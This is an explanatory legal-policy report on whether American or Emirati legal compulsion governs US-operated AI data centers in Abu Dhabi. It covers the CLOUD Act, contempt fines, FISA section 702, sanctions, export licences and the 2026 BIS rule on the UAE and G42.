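# Whose orders bind US-run data centers in the UAE: American and Emirati legal compulsion, and who could admit inspectors

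## Who owns, runs and regulates the American data centers in Abu Dhabi

Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and OpenAI are among the American companies that run, or are preparing to run, cloud and artificial intelligence (AI) data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven emirates on the Gulf. The largest project is in the emirate of Abu Dhabi, where G42, an Emirati AI group, is constructing the buildings. Both the United States, the home state where the American companies have their headquarters, and the UAE, the host state where the data centers are located, can use legal compulsion. This means they can give the companies orders and punish them for disobeying.

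Suppose a US court orders Microsoft to produce an Abu Dhabi government agency's files, which Microsoft stores in the emirate, and Emirati law makes it a crime to give those files to a foreign state. The court can hold Microsoft in contempt if it refuses, but the company's staff in Abu Dhabi risk prosecution if it complies. Conversely, an Emirati security agency might demand an American customer's records that US law protects, or tell a company to keep serving a client whom the US Commerce Department has ordered it to cut off. An international agreement on AI could also create a conflict if one government promised to let foreign inspectors examine the machines and the other refused them entry.

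The company in these examples is the operator, which runs the computers and the cloud service but may own neither the building nor the chips. A data center has several layers: the land, the building, the power supply, the chips, the software that turns them into a cloud service, and the encryption keys that make stored data readable. Staff maintain the site, and customers rent its capacity. Who can carry out an order depends on which layer it concerns. An engineer near Seattle can copy a file in Abu Dhabi if Microsoft holds the key, but somebody has to be in Abu Dhabi to unlock a door or remove a rack of chips.

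### G42 and Microsoft

G42 owns most of the Emirati side of these operations. Its subsidiary Khazna Data Centers builds and runs data center buildings, and another subsidiary, Core42, sells cloud services. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Khazna breaks ground on two data centers in Abu Dhabi*, Khazna operates 30 data centers across the UAE. The investment firms MGX, of Abu Dhabi, and Silver Lake, of the United States, took minority stakes in Khazna in April 2025.

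G42 has close ties to the state. Gulf News' *Stargate UAE* describes it as backed by the UAE's sovereign wealth fund. Arab News' *Microsoft to invest $1.5bn in UAE-based AI firm G42* (2024) identifies its chairman as Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan. He is also the UAE's national security adviser, a brother of its president and deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, and he chairs the emirate's council on AI and advanced technology. An American tenant in a Khazna building therefore has a landlord whose chairman is near the top of the UAE's security apparatus. In a dispute, the tenant might find it hard to tell whether a request from the landlord is also a government order.

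Microsoft has tied itself to G42 more closely than any other American cloud company. In April 2024 it announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board (Microsoft, 2024). The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement (IGAA), a contract on security and compliance that they drew up in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. The minority stake and single board seat let Microsoft influence G42 but not control it. G42 also depends on Microsoft, because it agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

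Microsoft's $1.5 billion stake in G42 is a small part of its spending in the UAE. In November 2025 the company put the total at $15.2 billion between 2023 and 2029. About $7.3 billion of that falls before the end of 2025: the G42 stake, more than $4.6 billion of capital spending on data centers, and more than $1.2 billion in local running costs. The remaining $7.9 billion, for 2026 to 2029, includes more than $5.5 billion for further AI and cloud infrastructure. Microsoft has since announced a wider plan to invest more than $10 billion by 2030 across the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, according to Arab News' *Microsoft plans to invest over $10bn in the Gulf* (2026), a Reuters story. It is unclear how far the two sums overlap.

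Microsoft brought the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 processors into the UAE under export licences from the Biden administration, and in September 2025 the Trump administration licensed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. Microsoft uses the chips to serve its own models and those of OpenAI, Anthropic and others to customers in the UAE.

Some of the new capacity will sit in G42's buildings. *Microsoft and G42 accelerate UAE's digital future with major data centre expansion*, the companies' joint release on Zawya, describes a 200-megawatt expansion that Khazna would start delivering before the end of 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft, G42 Announce Major UAE Data Centre Expansion* reports that Khazna will both build and operate this capacity. Operating a data center usually means running the building, including its power, cooling and guards, while the tenant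 runs the servers, but even on that reading, people who work for G42 will control who enters.

### The campus and Stargate UAE

On 15 May 2025 President Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the unveiling of a UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. The plan was for 5 gigawatts of data center capacity on ten square miles; one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 builds the campus and operates it in partnership with several American companies, and only approved cloud providers and US hyperscalers (very large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle) may use the computing power. The two governments pledged to work together to check who the customers are.

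Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, promised more broadly that American companies would operate the data centers and offer American-managed cloud services throughout the region, in a statement included in the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). A longer version in Verdict adds that the agreement has strong security guarantees against the diversion of US technology, meaning its transfer to users Washington has not approved. Lutnick's promise is very important to the American claim of authority because a company that operates a site can carry out American orders there. But he did not say who would own the data centers, and a minister's statement in a press release creates no legal duty.

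The campus's first large tenant, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, was announced a week later. According to the partners' joint announcement, SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), G42 will build the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, Nvidia will supply the chips and Cisco will supply the networking. The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi* reports that G42 is paying for it. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* says that the company developed the deal in close coordination with the US government, and that the UAE will also invest in Stargate sites in the United States.

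The first 200 megawatts are running late. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, expected them to be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (The National, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, 2025). Khazna announced only in December 2026 that it had finished the two buildings (Nagraj, *UAE–US AI Campus*, 8 December 2026). The site is now entering commissioning, when engineers test the equipment before regular service, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The UAE Embassy page *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* promises 500 megawatts in 2026, more than the two 100-megawatt buildings can supply.

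The research group Epoch AI, which tracks data centers through satellite images and company disclosures, put the site's working capacity at zero in mid-November. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) estimates that the first two buildings will have the computing power of 253,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and that the full gigawatt will have that of about two million, probably in early 2028. An H100 does roughly three times the work of an A100. By that rough conversion, the first two buildings would have about ten times the computing power of all the chips Microsoft had reported for the UAE by November 2025.

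Emirati officials began to revise the plan for the rest of the campus after Iranian strikes on Gulf states in 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Four of Reuters' sources expected a network of sites across the country instead. The first phase stays where it is, near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

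### Who holds each layer

The table compares three kinds of site: a cloud region that a hyperscaler runs for itself, Microsoft's capacity in Khazna buildings, and Stargate UAE.

| Layer | Hyperscaler's own cloud region | Microsoft in Khazna buildings | Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Emirati territory; owner not named | Emirati territory; owner not named | Emirati territory; owner not named |
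| Building | The hyperscaler, as owner or tenant | Khazna | G42, through Khazna |
| Power | Emirati utilities | Emirati utilities, through Khazna's electrical plant | Nuclear, solar and gas plants in the UAE |
| Chips | The hyperscaler | Microsoft, to judge by its export licences | Probably G42; OpenAI uses them |
| Cloud software | The hyperscaler | Microsoft, sometimes with Core42's controls on top | OpenAI and Oracle |
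| Encryption keys | Provider or customer, depending on the contract | Provider or customer, depending on the contract; Core42's part unclear | Not disclosed |
| Staff | The hyperscaler and its contractors | Khazna for the building, Microsoft for the cloud | OpenAI and Oracle for the cluster, probably Khazna for the building |
| Customers | Emirati and regional companies, public bodies and consumers | Emirati public bodies and companies | OpenAI, and through it Emirati agencies, companies and the public |

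Some of these entries are less certain than others. Microsoft does not separate the data centers it owns from those it leases, so part of what appears to be its own region may be in leased buildings. The power entries assume ordinary supply from local utilities, as at Khazna's 100-megawatt site in Ajman, a different emirate. Blackridge Research's *Khazna QAJ1 Ajman Data Center Project*, a commercial tracker, lists a state utility as that site's supplier and Microsoft as its main tenant.

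Stargate UAE differs most from the other two in who owns the chips. Microsoft imports chips for its own use. Epoch AI thinks G42 is the likely owner of the chips at Stargate UAE, though it also notes reports that G42, Oracle or both may buy 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If G42 does own them, the American operators are running Emirati property in an Emirati building, and an order to OpenAI to switch off the cluster would apply to machines that belong to another company.

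Encryption keys are the least visible layer of control and may matter most for data. First Abu Dhabi Bank, the UAE's largest, agreed in 2024 to move its data center to Microsoft's Azure cloud and to use a "sovereign controls" platform that Core42, an Emirati company, has built on top of it. If Microsoft holds the keys, a US court can obtain readable records through Microsoft. If the bank or Core42 holds them and Microsoft does not, Microsoft can hand over only encrypted data, and the court would need some power over an Emirati company to get readable records. Microsoft did not specify in its announcement who holds the keys.

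### Making a rule, judging a case, enforcing an order

International law gives both governments a good claim to regulate these sites. Under the territorial principle, a state may make rules for whatever happens on its soil, whoever does it. The UAE's data, cybercrime and security laws therefore bind Microsoft in Abu Dhabi as they bind local businesses. Under the nationality principle, a state may also make rules for its own citizens and companies wherever they act. The United States can therefore tell Microsoft what to do with a server abroad, as Congress did for stored data in the CLOUD Act of 2018. American export rules, which the Commerce Department relaxed for the UAE in July 2026, rest on another, more disputed claim, that the United States may regulate American technology even when others hold it.

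A subsidiary that an American company sets up under Emirati law is an Emirati company by the test the International Court of Justice applied in *Barcelona Traction* (1970). That case concerned a Canadian company with mostly Belgian shareholders. The court looked to the company's place of incorporation and registered office, and ruled that Belgium had no right to bring a claim on its behalf. The US government usually reaches such a subsidiary by giving orders to its American parent. Microsoft's team of almost 1,000 in the UAE includes 40 nationalities, so an American rule that binds US citizens abroad would cover only some of the people in a data center, while Emirati law covers everyone inside.

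These principles determine who may make a rule. Lawyers distinguish that power from the power of courts to judge a case and the power of officials to enforce the result by searching premises, seizing property or arresting people. The power to enforce, called enforcement jurisdiction, normally stops at the border.

The classic authority on a state's legal power abroad is the *Lotus* case. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight people on the Turkish ship died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch, and France objected. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, ruled for Turkey. It held that states have wide freedom to apply their laws and their courts' authority to events abroad, but that a state may not exercise its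 power on another state's territory unless some rule, such as a treaty, permits it. Later lawyers have narrowed the first holding, but the second still stands. Turkey had complied with it by waiting until the officer was in a Turkish port.

Congress can pass a law that covers the Abu Dhabi files, and a judge in New York can apply it to Microsoft. If the company refuses to comply, the judge can fine it and marshals can seize its property in the United States, but they cannot enter a data center in Abu Dhabi and take the disks. Emirati police can, but they have no power over Microsoft's bank accounts in Seattle. Each government has full physical power over whatever part of the company lies within its borders, so if their orders conflict, the outcome depends on which part's loss would hurt the company more.

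A host state can consent to foreign officers enforcing their own country's laws on its soil, and the UAE has done so before. US Customs and Border Protection officers work at a preclearance facility in Abu Dhabi, where they inspect travelers bound for the United States and, according to the embassy, enforce US laws. Three views of who has final authority over the data centers differ partly on whether the two governments have agreed to anything comparable for them.

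There are three views on whose orders would prevail. One is that the United States would prevail, because American companies run the machines and cannot survive without American courts, chips and markets. Another is that the UAE would prevail, because only Emirati officials can reach the buildings, the power supply and the people on site. The third is that there is little left to dispute, because the two governments and the companies have already agreed on who may use the machines, on what terms and under whose supervision.

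## US court orders that follow the company

A US judge who wants a file stored in Abu Dhabi orders Microsoft, in Washington State, to produce it, and no American official enters the UAE. Supporters of American authority argue that such an order respects the *Lotus* rule against exercising power on another state's territory, because the court acts only in the United States.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), a white paper on the CLOUD Act, also argues that it would be impractical to let a server's location decide which state can demand a file. Large providers split files into pieces and move them automatically between countries, and sometimes even the provider does not know where a file is, so investigators would have to follow it from one government to the next. The department also denies that the American rule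 is unusual. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which had more than 60 parties at the time, requires each party to be able to order companies on its territory to hand over data they control, with no exception for data stored abroad. The department lists France, Ireland, Brazil and the United Kingdom among the countries that claim this power.

Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026) concludes that providers headquartered in the United States cannot guarantee to keep data beyond American legal process, wherever they store it and whatever they promise by contract. It cites Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate in June 2025, in which the company conceded the main point.

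### Microsoft Ireland

Microsoft once challenged this rule and won for a time. In December 2013, federal agents investigating drug crime obtained a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft email account. The messages were on a server in Dublin run by a Microsoft subsidiary. Microsoft could have retrieved them from the United States, but it refused, arguing that an American warrant had no force in Ireland and that the US government should ask the Irish authorities for help. Two judges in New York ruled against the company. Microsoft then agreed to be held in contempt, without a fine, so that it could appeal.

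In July 2016 the federal appeals court in New York sided with Microsoft, ruling that the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 law behind the warrant, did not apply to data stored abroad. No court had read the law that way before, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, and many other courts disagreed. Some providers nevertheless began to refuse orders for data on foreign servers, even in investigations of Americans for crimes in the United States.

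The government took the case to the Supreme Court, but Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, before the justices ruled, and the Court dismissed the case as moot. The appeals court had only interpreted a statute and had not held that the Constitution or international law forbids Congress to reach data abroad, so Congress could reverse the result by adding a sentence to the statute.

### How the CLOUD Act works

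Section 2713 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code requires a provider to preserve, back up or disclose the communications and customer records in its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States. To apply it to a data center in Abu Dhabi, a court has to decide whether the operator is a provider, falls under the court's jurisdiction and controls the data, and whether investigators have the right kind of order.

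The law covers providers of electronic communication services, which let users send and receive messages, and remote computing services, which offer the public computer storage or processing. The U.S. Department of Justice gives email companies, phone companies, social media platforms and cloud storage services as examples, and excludes companies that only do some business over the internet. Microsoft's Azure and the public clouds of Amazon and Oracle clearly qualify. OpenAI probably does too when it offers ChatGPT to the public. Khazna probably does not, because it supplies buildings and power. Oracle's status at Stargate UAE is less certain if OpenAI is its only customer there, because a remote computing service must be offered to the public.

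American courts can easily establish jurisdiction over a company based in the United States. The CLOUD Act did not extend their jurisdiction to anyone new, so G42 and its cloud company Core42 must answer an American court only if they have enough dealings with the United States to make that fair. Judges decide this case by case and consider how deliberately the foreign company has sought American business.

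Under section 2703, the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, investigators can get a customer's name, address, payment details and session times with a subpoena. For fuller records, such as detailed logs, they usually need a court order, and must give the judge specific facts showing that the records matter to an ongoing criminal investigation. For the contents of communications, they normally get a warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that a particular crime has occurred and that the account holds evidence of it. The government does not have to tell the customer that it has obtained records, and a judge can forbid the provider to tell them.

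These requirements tie the Act's strongest powers to criminal investigations. An investigation into AI chip smuggling would qualify, since violating export controls can be a crime. A routine check of an operator's compliance with an international AI agreement would not qualify unless Congress had made violating the agreement a crime.

Justice Department policy also tells prosecutors to ask a business for its own data before going to its cloud provider, if that is practical and would not compromise the investigation. *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act* (Daskal 2026) proposes writing this policy into law. The policy gives an Emirati ministry little protection, because a prosecutor who expected the ministry to refuse or to destroy evidence could go straight to Microsoft.

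### Control and contempt

A US court can order an American company to produce data held by its Emirati subsidiary if the court has jurisdiction over the parent and the parent controls the data. Whether the parent has enough control depends on the facts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Legal ownership of the data does not matter. The department cites official guidance on the Budapest Convention, under which a company controls data stored elsewhere if it can freely produce the data from within the territory of the state giving the order.

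American courts use two tests to decide whether a company controls documents sought in a civil lawsuit. Some ask whether the company has a legal right to obtain the documents, while others ask whether it can obtain them in practice. A parent that owns all of a subsidiary and runs the same cloud software worldwide would probably meet both tests. Microsoft, for example, would struggle to argue that it had no control over an Azure server in Abu Dhabi that its engineers near Seattle maintain every day.

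Microsoft would have a better defense if only the customer or Core42 held the encryption keys, because inability to comply is a defense to civil contempt. The CLOUD Act does not require providers to decrypt data, though it does not stop another law from requiring this. Microsoft also does not control G42's own records, because as a minority shareholder it cannot order G42's staff to hand them over.

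A company that can comply with an order but refuses can be held in contempt. Judges usually impose a daily fine until the company obeys, and they can make the fine increase over time. In 2023 Twitter missed a deadline to hand over data from Donald Trump's account under a warrant issued under the Stored Communications Act. The judge set a fine of $50,000 for the first day, doubling each day. Twitter complied three days late and owed $350,000, and a federal appeals court upheld the fine.

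Microsoft could easily pay $350,000, but on the same schedule it would owe more than $800 million after two weeks and more than $100 billion after three. An appeals court would probably intervene before the total grew that large. Even so, the main strength of the American case is that the judge can make refusal cost more than any contract in Abu Dhabi is worth, and can collect the money without Emirati help.

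### The motion to quash and the missing agreement

Section 2703(h) lets a provider file a motion to quash, which asks the court to cancel or change a demand for the contents of communications. The provider has 14 days to file and must reasonably believe that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident, and that disclosure would create a material risk of violating the law of a "qualifying foreign government". While the court considers the motion, the provider must preserve the data but usually does not have to produce it.

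The judge may grant the motion only after finding that disclosure would break the foreign law, that the customer is foreign, and that the interests of justice favor the provider. The statutory factors for that last finding include both governments' interests, the penalties the provider or its employees could face, the customer's and the provider's ties to the United States, the importance of the data to the investigation, and whether investigators could get it in a less harmful way.

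If an Abu Dhabi government agency stored its files with Microsoft, the company could not file a CLOUD Act motion against a US order for them, because the UAE is not a qualifying foreign government. To qualify, a state must have an executive agreement with the United States in force under the act, and its own laws must give providers similar chances to object. Several of the statute's factors would otherwise help Microsoft, since the agency would be a foreign customer and Emirati law might expose Microsoft's local staff to prosecution for disclosing the files. Microsoft could still ask for relief under the older, judge-made doctrine of comity, which Congress left in place.

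Only the United Kingdom and Australia had CLOUD Act executive agreements as of March 2026, according to Daskal. The British agreement took effect in 2022 and the Australian one in 2024, Lawfare reports. Talks with Canada and the European Union have stalled, and DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) describes an EU agreement as unlikely while transatlantic relations remain frozen. The U.S. Department of Justice's official document collection, *CLOUD Act Resources*, includes material on these four partners but none on the UAE.

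The UAE would find it hard to qualify for such an agreement. The US attorney general would have to certify to Congress that Emirati law and practice protect privacy and civil liberties, on criteria that include the rule of law, human rights and clear limits on government data collection. An independent authority would have to review Emirati demands made under the agreement. Those demands could not target Americans or infringe freedom of speech, but the UAE prosecutes people for criticizing the state online. Even with an agreement in force, the judge hearing the motion could excuse Microsoft but would not have to.

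Washington is defending the Act against foreign critics. On 23 November 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent diplomats a cable, which Reuters reviewed, about governments that want to keep sensitive data away from American authorities. International Business Times' *The U.S.'s Reach Into Foreign Data is Facing Pushback* (2026) reports that diplomats have until 19 December to raise the matter and to challenge policies that could shut American companies out of government contracts. The Emirati daily Al Bayan has also covered the dispute, in *بياناتك ليست بعيدة عن يد واشنطن* (2026), under a headline saying that readers' data is not far from Washington's hand even when it is stored outside America.

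A mutual legal assistance treaty would offer a slower route that avoids the conflict. American prosecutors would ask the other government for evidence, and its officials would obtain it under their own law and send it back, often after many months. The United States and the UAE signed such a treaty in 2022, but it is unclear whether it has entered into force. Even if it has, it would not let a company file the motion to quash, because section 2703(h) requires an executive agreement. It also would not require prosecutors to use the slower route, because the Justice Department treats treaty requests and direct orders to companies as alternatives.

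### Which AI records an order can reach

The Stored Communications Act dates from 1986, and its categories fit some AI records better than others. The table shows how the Act most likely applies to the records of an American operator in Abu Dhabi.

| Record | Does the CLOUD Act cover it? | What investigators would normally need |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, address, payment details and session times | Yes | Subpoena |
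| Logs of which chips a customer used and for how long | Yes, as customer records | Court order based on specific facts |
| Prompts, answers and stored files | Yes, in most cases, as contents | Warrant |
| Model weights stored for a customer | Probably, as contents | Warrant |
| The operator's own model weights | No, because they are not a customer's | Grand jury subpoena |
| Chip inventories, power readings and maintenance records | No, unless they concern a particular customer | Grand jury subpoena |

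Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are the most valuable item in the table, and whether a US order reaches them is among the least certain questions. Federal law defines an electronic communication broadly enough to include almost any transfer of data over a network, so weights that a customer uploads to the cloud should qualify. Section 2703 also covers material that a remote computing service creates by processing what a customer sends it. When a customer trains a model on rented chips, the weights are created by processing the customer's code and data. A customer could object that Congress was thinking of letters and business files when it wrote the law in 1986, but the wording favors the government.

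At Stargate UAE, the same file might fall into different rows depending on which company receives the order. OpenAI's model weights are its own property if prosecutors go to OpenAI, but a customer's files if they go to Oracle and Oracle stores them.

These orders concern information. The CLOUD Act gives nobody the right to enter a building, remove a server or open a site to inspectors, and it does not let a judge order a cluster shut down. Section 2703 does not require an officer to be present when a provider carries out a warrant, because the company searches its own systems and sends the results. Ordinary American search warrants authorize officers to enter premises and seize property, but they do not extend to a commercial building in Abu Dhabi.

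An inspector could still use the records to answer many questions, such as who rented the chips, when and for how long, but could not use them to prove that the operator's logs were complete or that the building held no other machines.

### Subpoenas, sanctions and intelligence directives

A grand jury, the panel of citizens that investigates serious federal crimes, can subpoena records that fall outside the CLOUD Act. Its subpoenas can require any company under US jurisdiction, not only cloud providers, to produce business records that the company controls, including records abroad. Prosecutors can issue one without first showing a judge probable cause. A subpoena could cover Microsoft's lease with Khazna, its lists of installed chips and its correspondence with G42, although section 2703 still governs demands for the contents of customers' communications.

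Sanctions can force an operator to stop serving a customer. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president forbid Americans to deal with a foreign person or company, and the Treasury Department publishes the names. If the department named an Emirati customer of Azure, Microsoft would have to close the account, which it could do from the United States. Deliberate violations carry up to 20 years in prison. Most sanctions programs cover an American company's foreign branches but not its separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries, though the programs on Iran and Cuba cover both. When a program does not cover a subsidiary, the American parent and its American employees generally may not help the subsidiary do what they could not do themselves.

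Intelligence agencies have had a broader power than prosecutors under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). It lets them direct American providers to help collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. A special court approves the procedures once a year but does not review each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). An Emirati official who uses an American email or cloud service could lawfully be a target.

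Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. Existing directives remain binding until they run out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The surveillance court can still hold a provider in contempt for disobeying one, and a provider that obeys is still protected from lawsuits. The court approved the latest procedures on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center, so collection should be able to continue until March 2027. Yahoo tested a similar arrangement in 2008 by refusing a directive after an earlier surveillance law had lapsed. The court ordered it to comply, and the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day.

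Congress may revive the section before then. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew it before the new Congress takes office, while Senator Ron Wyden and others are holding out for major reforms such as a warrant requirement. That warrant would apply to searches for Americans' communications and would not protect an Emirati customer. If the section is not renewed, the agencies will generally need an order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An Emirati ministry would easily meet that test because it is part of a foreign government.

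Congress has also widened the range of companies that must help. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the surveillance court ruled in 2022 that an unnamed company did not count as a provider for part of a directive, because it had no access to communications there. Congress changed the definition in 2024. The Congressional Record's *Explanatory Statement on the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024) describes the change as a technical response to new technology, but the definition in the U.S. Code now includes other service providers with access to equipment that may transmit or store communications. The law firm ZwillGen thought similar language in an earlier bill would appear to cover data centers, companies that rent out server space and business landlords. Khazna might fit the new definition, but an American court would still need jurisdiction over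 it.

Section 702 lacks the CLOUD Act's provision on data stored abroad, and the Congressional Research Service describes it as authority for domestic electronic surveillance. It is therefore less certain than a CLOUD Act warrant to reach a file that never leaves Abu Dhabi. Because it authorizes secret intelligence collection, it is also a poor basis for an inspection whose results other governments would need to see and trust.

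### How many foreign data centers American companies run

How far all these orders reach depends on how much of the world's computing American companies operate. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) estimated this in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, using 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States. For each of 193 countries, they asked the AI search tool Perplexity about "sovereign compute projects" and searched further by hand when it found nothing clear. They reviewed every entry themselves and found projects in 123 countries. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services there. Because few projects disclose their chips, the researchers used reported investment, $360 billion in total, as a stand-in for computing power.

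American companies operated 18% of the projects by number but 48% by investment value, because their projects tended to be large. Among projects with reported AI uses, American companies operated 27% by number and 56% by value. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects by number and 5% by value.

Richardson and colleagues then combined their result with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is inside the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% gives 76% of world capacity over which the US government could claim authority, through either its location or its operator. The same calculation with the AI figure gives 80%.

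These totals are rough. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment value, so the American share outside the United States could be anywhere from 48% to 84% of the sample. If data on Chinese projects are missing, the true worldwide share would be lower than estimated. Investment is an imperfect measure of computing power, since construction costs vary between countries and large buyers get discounts. The 54% figure comes from a count of hyperscale data centers, so the 76% total mixes two measures. Asking about "sovereign" projects may also have favored those that governments promote.

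The researchers stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the Abu Dhabi campus was announced. Their method would count Stargate UAE as an American-operated data center, although G42 is constructing the buildings and probably owns the chips. They caution that a legal claim over an operator does not amount to control of the site. Control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments, and they expect the United States would probably have to negotiate such claims with host countries.

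## US power over chips and company ownership

American export controls apply to the chips, so they can bind companies that a US court could not order to produce a file. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces these controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations cover goods made in the United States and many advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including Nvidia processors made in Taiwan. They restrict a chip's export, its re-export between foreign countries, and its transfer within a country, which includes any change in who uses it or for what purpose. If G42 wanted to sell a rack of restricted processors to another company in Abu Dhabi, it might need the US government's permission, even though neither company is American and the rack would stay in the country.

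Supporters of American authority argue that the data centers cannot grow without more chips, and that the US government can withhold those chips or attach terms to each shipment. They add that most of the companies receiving the chips are already American, and that G42, the main exception, may become American too.

### How a licence binds its holder

A company that ships under an export licence must meet the licence's conditions, and BIS can apply some of them to the foreign recipient. Exporters must keep records for five years and show them to BIS on request. BIS can change, suspend or revoke a licence without notice. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. The civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction, or $2 billion for a billion-dollar shipment of chips. BIS can also bar an offender from dealing in any goods that the regulations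 cover, which could be worse for a cloud company than the fine.

BIS does not publish the individual licences it grants, but Axios' *Scoop* describes one from September 2024 for a site that Microsoft operates in the UAE. According to Axios' unnamed sources, Microsoft had to keep out personnel from countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China) and anyone under Treasury sanctions or on BIS's blacklist, the Entity List. The restrictions covered people physically in China, the Chinese government and employees of any organization headquartered in China. Microsoft also could not let people from D:5 countries use the site to train models.

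These conditions went further than court orders that reach a company's data wherever it is stored, because they determined who could enter a building in Abu Dhabi and what customers could do with the machines inside. They would also have barred a Chinese government official on an international inspection team from entering.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", with continuing checks by BIS, but does not list the requirements. A January 2026 rule on chips for China (Federal Register, 2026) is an example of what BIS can require. It requires the recipient to screen its customers to keep unauthorized users from reaching the chips remotely,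 and it lets the supplier ship to China and Macau no more than half as many units of a product as it ships for use in the United States.

### The July 2026 rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have strictly limited how many AI chips the UAE and most other countries could receive and set conditions on their use, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which left individual licences as the main legal means of attaching conditions to chips in the UAE. In July 2026, BIS stopped requiring those licences for the most important buyers.

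*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a rule BIS published in the Federal Register, took effect on 10 July without a comment period. BIS groups countries by how far it trusts them. The rule removed the UAE from Group D:3, for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and Group D:4, for those that raise concerns about missiles. It added the UAE to Group A:5, which includes India, South Korea and many European states.

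The new grouping alone would have freed buyers in the UAE from the licence requirement for AI chips. The regulations in force at the time required a licence for the most advanced chips worldwide, but BIS enforced this only for certain D-group countries and for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, not for other buyers in A:5 countries. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE as a special case, but let approved entities, listed in Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the regulations, receive the chips without an individual licence.

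| Recipient in the UAE | Licence for AI chips? | Other sensitive goods under the A:5 exception? | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | Yes, though BIS intends to review applications favorably | No | None |
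| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Yes, unless BIS approves them | No, unless BIS approves them | None |

The exception in the third column, Strategic Trade Authorization, lets exporters ship some military and other sensitive goods without an individual licence. A company that wants to join the list applies to BIS. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

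The eight companies with permanent approval on this list are all American, which supports the case for American authority, but the permanent approval of Emirati government agencies weakens it. The UAE's defense ministry could buy chips for its own data center without any American operator, and a US prosecutor would find a foreign ministry much harder to punish than Microsoft. BIS limited this route by excluding state-owned corporations and the agencies' contractors. If a ministry hired G42 to receive and run the chips after G42's approval ended, the shipment would probably need a licence.

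Khazna is not on the list. Only the American companies' entries cover all subsidiaries, and G42's entry names just one, G42 Cloud Technology. Khazna can still be a landlord, because a company that supplies only the building and power does not receive or use the chips. It would probably need a licence to take delivery of chips for itself.

### The April 2027 deadline

BIS described the end of G42 and Core42's approval in two ways. The rule's preamble, the explanation published with the regulation, requires the companies to apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies on or before April 6, 2027". But a note in the regulation itself ends their approval automatically on that date unless BIS gives further notice, and does not mention their nationality.

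The preamble suggests that G42 would keep its approval if it became American in March 2027 and BIS did nothing, but under the note G42 would lose the approval. The note would probably prevail, because a preamble can help a court interpret a regulation but cannot override its text. BIS could also extend the approval by notice even if G42 remained entirely Emirati. Becoming American is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for G42 to keep its approval, which depends on a decision by BIS.

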